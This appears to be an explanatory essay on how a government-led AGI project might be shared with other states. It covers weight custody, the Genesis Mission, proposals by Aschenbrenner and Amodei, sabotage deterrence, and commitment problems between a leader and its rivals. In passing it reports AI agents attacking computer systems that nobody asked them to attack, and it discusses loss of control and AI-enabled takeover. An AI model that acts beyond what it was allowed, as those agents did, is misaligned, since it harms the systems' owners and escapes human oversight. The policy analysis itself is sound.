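# Turning a National AGI Project into an International One

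## What it would mean to share a national AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. Officials and researchers in the United States commonly treat it as a source of great economic and military advantage. Some policy writers have proposed that one government, usually the American one, build it first and then share it with allies and perhaps with rivals. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known version of this proposal in 2024. By December 2026, no government had built AGI.

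A national AGI project is a effort by one government, which funds and directs it, to build AGI. Companies may still do most of the work, and they did much of it in the Manhattan Project, the comparison politicians make most often. Internationalizing such a project means moving its ownership or control to a body in which several states have a binding say.

### The route in four steps

The proposals differ in detail, but the route runs like this:

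1. A government forms a project. It pays for the work and decides what the builders train, when they release it and who may use it.
2. The project takes the lead, getting ahead of its nearest rival by some margin of time or capability.
3. The leading government makes an offer to other states. It gives them some share in the project, usually in return for something, such as a promise to stop building rival systems or to follow common safety rules.
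4. Control passes to a joint body.

Only the fourth step makes the project international. A government could be generous at the third step without taking the fourth, for example by selling forty countries cheap access to its system while keeping every decision about that system to itself. It could also announce its offer early, before it has any lead, in which case other states would have to judge a promise about a system that does not yet exist.

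### Access, equity, votes and custody

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. The weights are an AGI project's most valuable product, and they are stored in a file that a thief or a partner could copy. A government can share the use of the model, or the money it earns, without handing over the weights.

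Sharing a national AGI project can mean giving partner countries any of four things: access, equity, votes and custody. Access is permission to use a system that someone else owns and can switch off. Equity is a share in the project's profits, with or without votes. Votes are a formal say in decisions about training, release and use. Custody is possession of the weights and the computers that run them. It can be physical, with the machines on the partner's territory, or cryptographic, so that nobody can unlock the weights without the partner's key.

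A state can have access to an AGI system, equity in the project, votes on its decisions or custody of the weights without having any of the others. Suppose the United States ran an AGI project from a data center in Virginia and made a separate deal with each of four partners. Japan gets access through accounts for its ministries. Norway gets equity through its sovereign wealth fund, which buys non-voting shares and receives a twentieth of the profits. Canada gets a vote through its delegate to a council that must approve each new training run, but it gets no accounts or dividends. Britain gets custody of a full copy of the weights, which it guards in a second data center, but by treaty it may not run them, and it gets no profits or seat on the council.

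The bargains also differ in how easily Washington could go back on them. It could close the Japanese accounts immediately. It could withhold Norway's dividend and leave the Norwegians to sue in an American court. It could ignore the Canadian delegate, because the training computers are in Virginia. But it could get Britain's copy of the model back only with British help. Custody is therefore the hardest thing for a leader to give, because a British government that chose to break the treaty could start running the model itself.

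### From a commission's recommendation to the Genesis Mission

The official idea of an American AGI project goes back to November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made it the top recommendation. The report asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission is a bipartisan panel that Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. Its definition of AGI was stricter than the usual one, requiring systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

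They also proposed that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that requires American suppliers to fill defense orders ahead of others. Private firms would build AGI while the government paid and set the goal, which fits the definition of a national AGI project well.

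All 12 commissioners approved the report, and they counted this proposal among the ten most important of their 32. But the Commission only advises Congress. Its recommendation did not specify a funding amount or any partner countries, and the stated aim was American leadership in AGI. The commissioners asked for the first two steps of the route and did not address the third and fourth.

Three months later, a cabinet member used the same language. On February 28, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the original Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. He told reporters, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2", and said the United States had to win this race as it had won the first (WPLN, *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*). The policy he announced that day was narrower than the phrase suggests. His department would promote nuclear energy, mainly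 to power AI. He also stopped by an event where scientists from nine national laboratories tried out leading AI models. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* lists OpenAI and Anthropic as the participating companies, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman accompanied Wright.

Some critics of the Manhattan Project comparison still wanted a national project. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposed the Apollo moon program as a better model, because it was public and civilian and had many uses. Matt Chessen had held a senior AI post at the State Department, and Craig Martell had held one at the Pentagon. They feared that a secret military effort would concentrate power within the United States and provoke a race with China that the United States might lose. They expected AGI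 to work more like a general-purpose technology, whose value comes from wide use across an economy, than like a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. If they are right, the leading country would have less to hand over than the lead-first proposals assume, since much of the benefit would depend on how each country used the technology.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with an executive order calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The operative clause more modestly sets up a national effort to speed up "the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". The Department of Energy is to build a shared platform that joins its supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences and robotic laboratories.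 Researchers will then use it on at least 20 national challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The order mentions other countries in only one sentence, which tells the president's science adviser to look for international scientific collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

### What Genesis had become by late 2026

By its first anniversary, the mission had grown well beyond the Department of Energy. Around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had pledged another $2.5 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Most of the corporate support came in October, when 11 firms promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. The chip maker Nvidia pledged the most, $1 billion, followed by its rival AMD with $500 million and OpenAI with $200 million. Anthropic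 and Google also contributed (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*).

The work is spread across many projects and institutions. The Department of Energy picked its first 278 projects in July 2026 from more than 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Further awards in October brought the total to 297.

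Money from Congress is less certain. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft in November offered about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, but Congress had not passed a budget for the year when Wilkinson's report came out late that month. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told her that funding was limiting its impact. Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo programs each cost roughly 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, which would be about $100 billion a year today. All federal and corporate commitments to Genesis together total less than a tenth of that annual amount.

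Genesis's purpose, more than its size, is the reason not to call it an AGI project. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists challenges ranging from pediatric cancer and the power grid to telescope data and the certification of nuclear weapon components. Each calls for AI fitted to one body of data rather than a general system. In October the Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence", a term that can mislead. The projects in its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include a simulation of a fusion device, tools for designing enzymes and a better way to extract rare-earth elements.

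Genesis research teams also rely on industry partners for their most capable general models. In the terms set out above, the government has access to these models, while the companies keep custody and make the decisions. But Trump's order does provide for training scientific models on federal supercomputers, and it has the department write rules on security, vetting and intellectual property for its corporate partners. A later administration that wanted a real AGI project could build on these arrangements, though nobody had ordered that by December 2026.

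### Why the first step has not happened

Private companies still build the strongest models and decide what to do with them. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, September 2026) makes this point against the nuclear analogy, observing that an American president alone can order a nuclear launch, whereas the heads of firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to release powerful AI models. By then the US government was moving closer to the companies, with proposals for government stakes in them and an export order in June 2026, but it was not funding and directing an effort to build AGI. American companies hold whatever lead the United States has, so a president who wanted to share it with other countries would first have to acquire it from them.

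The state's small role in AI development could change. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats that role as a break with the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, and gives a reason it may not last. RAND researchers had concluded that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing model weights without help from their own government. A government that has to guard the weights may soon want a say in decisions about the models.

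### Sharing a lead and founding a project together

Governments could also skip the national stage and found a joint project. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes one such project in *An international project to develop AGI*. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would invest, receive equity returns and ban all other training of frontier models in their territory.

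The joint body might look much the same on paper under both routes, but the bargaining that produces it would differ. When states found a project together, each brings something the others need. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it can ask for votes in return for its cooperation. Under the lead-first route, the Dutch negotiate after the leader has bought its chips and trained its model. They cannot undo that training, but they could still refuse to supply the machines that would print the next generation of chips, which is a real threat if the leader's advantage is short-lived.

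How much sharing matters depends on how large the project's lead turns out to be, which nobody knows in advance. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* includes a mild scenario in which progress meets bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. The leader would then still need its partners, though it would have less to offer them. At the other extreme, AI speeds up AI research so much that the first project to reach AGI becomes a de facto world government. An offer to share would be worth most in that case, but the leading state would no longer need anyone to accept it.

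Founding the project jointly would also require concessions, mostly from the United States. Washington would have to grant votes to eight other governments before anyone had built anything, and American companies, which now make the strongest models, would have to stop training new ones outside the joint project. The lead-first route requires neither concession at the start.

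## The case for leading first and sharing later

The lead-first route spares Washington those early concessions, but its supporters still have to explain why other countries should want the United States to get ahead. They argue that if the nearest rival is a year behind, a project can stop for some months to check that its systems are safe and still be in front when it resumes. They also argue that a lead makes the project's offer attractive, because other countries cannot get a comparable system anywhere else. The leader can then make the offer conditional on those countries no longer training their own frontier models.

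These claims are in tension. Every month the project spends on safety shortens the lead that makes its offer attractive. The leader also has to win its rivals' agreement before they finish their own systems, when it may not have much to show them.

### Aschenbrenner's two circles

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the plan in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that Washington would take charge of the American AGI effort between late 2026 and 2028. The leading companies would agree to merge their work, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would soon follow AGI, and being a few months ahead in developing it might decide a war.

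Aschenbrenner wanted the lead mainly so that there would be time to slow down for safety. He imagined officials who see ambiguous results in their safety tests, wonder whether to put off the next training run by three months, and then learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A project with a comfortable lead and good security could accept the delay, whereas competing companies would struggle to agree on one.

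He proposed to share the project with two circles of countries. The inner circle would follow the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. He would invite Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democratic allies. The outer circle would be much wider and could include non-democracies. Its members would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the United States would not use it offensively against them. In return they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military value. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program was one of his models.

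Countries in the outer circle would get access but no votes or custody. Only the allies in the inner circle might get a real say, if they received a veto over use like the one Churchill obtained. Aschenbrenner left open how the checks and balances would work. The outer-circle countries would also have to stop their own projects well before they saw most of the benefits, because he expected civilian uses to flourish once the most dangerous period had passed.

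### Amodei's entente, and what he has said since

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar "entente" strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain an advantage in powerful AI, use it to achieve "robust military superiority", and offer the benefits to a growing group of countries that supported the coalition. Countries outside the coalition would eventually find it better to join than to compete. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

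In his 2026 essays, he still supports the alliance but proposes a different use for the lead. In January, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to its AI industry. The Decoder described his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as Cold War logic because it treated cooperation mainly as something for like-minded democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies.

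By September Amodei wanted to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he rejected a halt because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He asked Washington to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping US export controls, and he welcomed a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents.

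Under the entente strategy of 2024, democracies would gain superiority first and their adversaries would come to terms afterwards. Amodei now wants Washington to talk to Beijing while the American lead is still modest.

### How long the lead would have to last

The plan leaves little time for slowing down, by Amodei's own figures. He believes that slowing down for "even an extra year or two", and using the time well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he also estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A project with a nine-month lead that stopped for a year would end up three months behind, unless its rival slowed down as well. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would preserve the American lead. That would work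 only if China joined in or export controls held it back.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China still insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

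Counting the lead in months may understate it, though. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, extra chips can do the work of extra researchers and run more experiments. A country with far more chips could then slow down at a dangerous point and speed up again later. Parrack notes that this could fail if China pooled its chips in one effort while American companies kept theirs apart, or if smugglers got around the export controls. A national project would at least pool American chips, which is a reason to form one regardless of any promise to share.

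Other governments would need to judge the lead for themselves before accepting an offer. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a leader must be ahead in, by how much and for how long. He notes that energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter. A country with cheap power and good factories might decide that a slightly older model was enough, and would then have little reason to give up training its own models.

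### Whether rivals would wait

A lead takes time to build, and rivals could try to stop the project in the meantime. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises this objection to the AGI Manhattan Project that the U.S.-China Commission recommended. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes the project as a desert compound that satellites could easily spot. If the Americans built superintelligence and kept control of it, they could dictate terms to Beijing. If they lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else. Either way, Beijing would have a reason to stop the project before it finished.

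"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin by spying. It could then use insiders to tamper with the training data or the weights, or hack the data center's cooling systems and nearby power plants. As a last resort, it could fire missiles. Burying the data center would offer limited protection, because building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

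The nuclear precedent is less clear than the analogy suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Sabotage also deters only if each side can see what the other is building and can reach it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think both conditions probably hold as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

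Supporters of the lead-first plan can also reply that sharing is meant to solve this problem. A government that expects a good share of the benefits has less reason to bomb the data center. Aschenbrenner hoped his outer circle would reduce the incentive to race in this way. But this works only if China trusts the promise during the months when the American project looks most threatening. Those months could also be dangerous because, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

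Founding the project jointly would not by itself remove the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues classify an international consortium as a variant of the same monopoly strategy. The Chinese government could see a joint project of nine democracies much as it would see an American one.

### Whether the race defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence but argues that they are reasons not to race. These assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments know this and put their own survival first.

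Suppose both beliefs are true. China would then see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. Chinese spies might steal enough of the work for China to keep up, and if they could not, China would have more reason to use force. A system that can defeat any army would also be catastrophic for its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even a perfectly obedient system would give a few officials or executives enough power to override Congress and the courts, and those people might not be the ones who had promised to share.

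Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, and they illustrate it with example payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which does not fit their description of the game.) A state should hold back if it expects its rival to do so, because 10 is better than 2, and race if it expects its rival to race, because 1 is better than 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice in both cases.

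Let *p* be the probability a state assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so a state needs only a little trust in its rival. But the threshold depends on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back.

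Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing makes sense. In it, an American government is 90 percent sure it could control superintelligence and sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The government considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. Racing then carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and holding back a 20 percent risk, so the government races. Adding the risk of war could reverse the result, as could a reliable way to check that China was holding back.

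A promise to share would change the payoffs as well. Suppose the United States races anyway and offers China a share worth 4 if it stays out. China gets 1 by racing, so it should stay out if it sees a better than one-in-four chance that Washington will keep its promise. The lead-first plan could then work even where mutual restraint had failed. It would not reduce the danger of losing control of the system, and the promised share would be worth nothing if that happened.

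Mutual restraint would be hard to verify. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but that is harder to believe in late 2026. Companies now train general models that they both sell to the public and use to build the next generation, so an inspector would have to find the forbidden research inside an ordinary business. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic said its Claude models accounted for more than 80 percent of code contributions to its codebase. The company also said that a credible slowdown would need leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

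*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Governments were not close to one in autumn 2026. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Trump had indicated that he was not interested in slowing AI development, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer added that the science of verification was still young, but they thought Beijing might change its mind once its own companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk.

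### How a national project compares with the alternatives

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. They compare four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. In the table, "bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

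| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project: Washington races for unilateral control of AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch: companies lead, with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage: countries slow each other down by threatening attacks | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

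The ratings are the researchers' own judgments. The national project gets the worst rating for everything except misuse, where central control of the technology helps. Moving from private companies to a government project leaves the rating for loss of control unchanged at high, but raises the risks of war and bad lock-in.

A supporter of sharing could object that the table describes a different plan, in which the national project aims at American control of AI worldwide, with no transfer at the end. A real transfer might well reduce the risk of bad lock-in, and a believable promise of one might reduce the risk of war. But the transfer would come too late to help with loss of control, because the builders would run that risk while they were still racing. People who think AI will be fairly easy to control will worry less about this, and much of the disagreement over the national project is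 about how hard that control will be. Barnett and Scher also acknowledge that MIRI's preferred option is difficult to implement.

### What the leader would give away

Security hawks object to the sharing itself. Most of their arguments concern today's chips and models, but the same reasoning would apply more strongly to AGI. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025 that chips and chipmaking tools were the biggest controllable factor that could let China catch up (Chhabra, 2025). In a May 2026 paper on American and Chinese prospects for 2028, Anthropic said the main task for the United States and its allies was to avoid squandering their advantage. On this view, a leader that shares AGI with a rival gives up the advantage it worked to gain.

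Sharing can also create security risks, even among allies. Every additional copy of the weights is another target for thieves, and a stolen copy of a very capable model could help terrorists design a weapon. For similar reasons, Washington briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026, even for friendly governments. Jacob Helberg, the architect of the US Pax Silica alliance on technology supply chains, said the aim was to keep infrastructure safe (The Star, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead*, 2026).

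The usual answer is to give other countries access to the model without letting any copy of the weights leave the United States. Countries that benefit from the project also have less reason to steal from it. But access that Washington can cut off in a crisis is a poor substitute for a national program, and a careful government might refuse to give up its own training for it. Sharing that is safer for the leader is therefore likely to persuade fewer countries to stop training their own models.

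### Starting alone or starting together

Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, compared a US-only government project with an international one in the January 2026 note that contains his draft treaty. He thought an international project would put more limits on any single country's power, have more legitimacy and be more likely to produce a formal agreement on sharing the benefits. It might also have a larger lead, because its members would pool their resources. That would give it more time to pause and reduce the pressure on it to build dangerous military systems. But it would also be more bureaucratic, so it might fall behind its competitors or manage the risks badly. With more governments involved, it could also be harder to protect from spies.

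MacAskill prefers the international project, though he says he is not confident. If he is right about pooling, the strongest argument for going alone is much weaker, because the United States could get a bigger lead with partners than without them. But he compares projects that are national or international from the beginning. A national project meant to become international later would have the dangers of the American version while it was being built, when limits on a single country's power might matter most. It would get the advantages of the international version only if the transfer took place.

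The plan could be coherent if the leader is far enough ahead to spend time on safety and its rivals believe the offer early enough to stop. But arguments like these cannot show whether a government would keep its side of the bargain. Aschenbrenner's main reason for the offer was to persuade other countries not to build superintelligence of their own, so once they had stopped, the United States would have much less to gain by keeping its promise.

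## Why a leader would delay or break its promise

A promise to share AGI is subject to what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which two sides could both gain from a bargain but one will later do better by breaking it. If both foresee this, they may never make the bargain.

### Why rational governments fail to agree

War destroys things that both sides want. Two governments that agree on who would win should therefore prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it could expect from fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons they may fail to reach one. Each may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and have reasons to bluff. Or they may agree about everything but still be unable to rely on each other's promises, because no higher authority will enforce them.

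Fearon uses unreliable promises to explain preventive war, in which a state that is losing ground attacks a rising one. In his model, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its neighbor is stronger, rather than a later attack, as people usually assume. The rising state would gladly promise to limit its demands, but it will have every reason to demand more later. War can therefore happen even if neither government is greedy or mistaken about the other.

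Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power and what a stronger Russia might do in the Balkans. Russia could in principle have promised to restrain itself there, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims only that this made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

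In an AGI race, the country with the leading project is the rising state and its rival is the declining state. The rival can attack with sabotage as well as missiles.

### A worked example

Suppose control of AGI is worth 1 a year to whoever has it, and both governments value each year at 90 percent of the year before. Permanent control is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

The leader has not finished its project. If the rival acts now, it has an even chance of taking the whole prize, worth 10, and the fight lowers each side's payoff by 1. Each side can therefore expect 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 4.

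If the rival waits, the leader pulls ahead and the rival's chance of winning falls to one in ten. Fighting would then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the rival, so it could no longer credibly threaten to fight, and the leader would not need to give it anything. The most the leader can offer the rival for waiting is the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. Fighting now is worth 4 to the rival, so it fights instead of waiting.

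A binding promise would solve the problem. Suppose the leader gave up this year's prize, worth 1, and 40 percent of every later year's prize. The later prizes are worth 9 in today's terms, so the rival would get 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 and the leader would get 5.4.

| What happens | Rival gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|
| The rival acts now | 4 | 4 |
| The rival waits, and the leader shares only this year's prize | 1 | 9 |
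| The rival waits, and the leader also shares 40 percent of every later year | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Both governments prefer the last row to the first, and any binding share between a third and five-ninths of the later years would leave both better off than a fight. But a year from now the leader will be able to keep a prize worth 10, and honoring the promise would leave it with only 6. The rival can already foresee this. The bargain fails only because the promise isn't binding, and the fight destroys 2 of the 10 that the two governments could have divided.

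The leader may be sincere when it makes the offer. It prefers 5.4 to 4 and would willingly sign a treaty that it could not break.

### How fast the lead grows

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a more general test that allows for a generous leader: bargaining breaks down whenever the most the leader can credibly offer is worth less than what its rival can get by acting now. Once the leader is ahead, it could get 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8, by fighting, so no promise to accept less than 8 is credible. That leaves at most 2 for the rival, which is worth 1.8 today. Adding the whole of this year's prize brings the offer to 2.8, still well short of the 4 the rival can get by acting now.

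Powell shows that the trouble comes from large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose the rival's chance of winning fell from 50 to 10 percent over ten years, by four points a year. The leader could then give the rival 76 percent of the prize in the first year, 72 percent in the second and so on down to 40 percent in the tenth, and then stop. Each year's share would be just large enough to make waiting as good as fighting for the rival. The leader would keep sharing because the rival could still hurt it. The rival would get the same 4 without a fight.

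So the same promise could be believable if AI progress were slow but not if it were fast. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call large and rapid economic shifts in power "exceedingly rare". That is somewhat reassuring if AGI spreads through the economy as earlier technologies did, but much less so if AI speeds up AI research so much that a lead of months becomes an overwhelming one.

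Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The example assumes that whoever wins keeps the prize forever. A cyberattack that shut down a data center for six months would accomplish much less, and the rival would soon face the same leader with the same doubtful promise. If sabotage only delays the leader, acting now is worth less than 4, and a rival might settle for a weaker promise.

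Giving up a national AGI project also resembles giving up strategic territory, which Fearon treats as a separate commitment problem. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union and Finland went to war. Aschenbrenner's outer circle requires a similar concession, because a country that closes its AGI project gives up one of its best means of making the leader keep the rest of the bargain.

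Fearon does see a solution, which is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength. The state may gain from this because others then have less reason to attack it. European powers sometimes did this by letting their neighbors take territory to match their own gains. For AGI, the leader would have to give partners something they could use against it while it still needed their patience. Several proposed commitment devices are based on this idea.

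### Why a leader might bind itself

Powerful states have sometimes accepted limits that nobody could have forced on them. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) argues that a state made suddenly powerful by winning a major war can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build institutions that also limit its own power. Britain tried to build such institutions in 1815, as did Woodrow Wilson in 1919. The United States went furthest between 1944 and 1951, when it led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and a security treaty with Japan.

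Ikenberry uses the term "strategic restraint" for a leading state's acceptance of rules that make it less likely to dominate or desert weaker states. Weaker states worry about both dangers, so they will cooperate willingly with a leader that accepts such rules, and the leader can lock in an order that suits it. In *Power and liberal order* (Ikenberry, 2005), he argues that the alternative, an American empire of client states and one-to-one deals, would be too expensive to maintain. Rules conserve the leader's power, and they may go on protecting its interests after countries such as China and India have caught up.

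In the worked example, a leader that has pulled ahead gets 1 a year if it keeps everything and 0.6 if it shares, so it does better by sharing if controlling resentful rivals would use up more than 0.4 a year. Sharing is also better for a leader that expects others to overtake it in eight years, provided the agreement would still hold after that. Keeping everything for eight years and getting nothing afterwards is worth 5.7, while getting 60 percent forever is worth 6.

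Costs can also push a leader to break its promise. Powell quotes a letter from 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, in which President Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". A country that shared AGI might also have to watch its partners indefinitely, and it could come to think that taking the technology back would be cheaper.

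The historical evidence for strategic restraint is mixed. Ikenberry's best case is 1945, but he acknowledges that the Cold War also held the allies together, and that Washington tried to lock in other countries while limiting its own commitments as much as possible. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's *After Victory* but doubted its central idea that institutions such as NATO can bind a leading state. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry had to test his theory against the Iraq War and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order.

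### What a decisive strategic advantage would change

Ikenberry thinks that a bigger gap in power makes an institutional bargain easier, because the leader can do without some immediate gains and weaker states are more eager for protection. On that reasoning, the country that built AGI first should be especially willing to share it.

But the leaders he studied still needed other countries. Even in 1945, the United States faced the Soviet Union and wanted diplomatic, economic and logistical support from allies. It also had reason to prepare for a time when it would be weaker. A decisive strategic advantage could remove both motives. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) define this as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. They imagine a project that automates more than 99 percent of the economy, quickly builds its own army, disarms other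 powers without bloodshed and prevents anyone else from developing superintelligence.

For a project like that, the cost of controlling rivals might fall from 0.4 a year to almost nothing, and the project would have no reason to expect its own decline. So a leader's interest in sharing may grow with its lead up to a point and then disappear. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the project might give power back, but say this "would be the project's choice".

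The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It estimates that a country that built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it did, other countries could not punish it for breaking earlier treaties. The estimate is one person's judgment, but the conclusion about treaties follows from the definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

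Other countries would have more influence before the lead became decisive. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that they could threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking parts to get access to the model weights. Ikenberry's theory best fits this period, when the leader is strong but still depends on others. Fearon's and Powell's theory applies if everyone expects that dependence to end suddenly. Much of the dispute over whether to believe an American promise is therefore about how long the dependence would last.

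### Obstacles in Washington

A president who sincerely wanted to share AGI could not do it alone. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 senators can always block one. Wilson's plan for the League of Nations failed this way. In March 1920, in the Senate's final vote on the treaty that contained it, a majority voted in favor but fell seven votes short of two-thirds.

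The president could avoid a Senate vote by making an executive agreement instead of a treaty, but a later president could drop it just as easily. President Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. An AGI treaty could need the votes of 67 senators, but even after ratification it may offer limited protection, because a president might be able to withdraw alone. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate.

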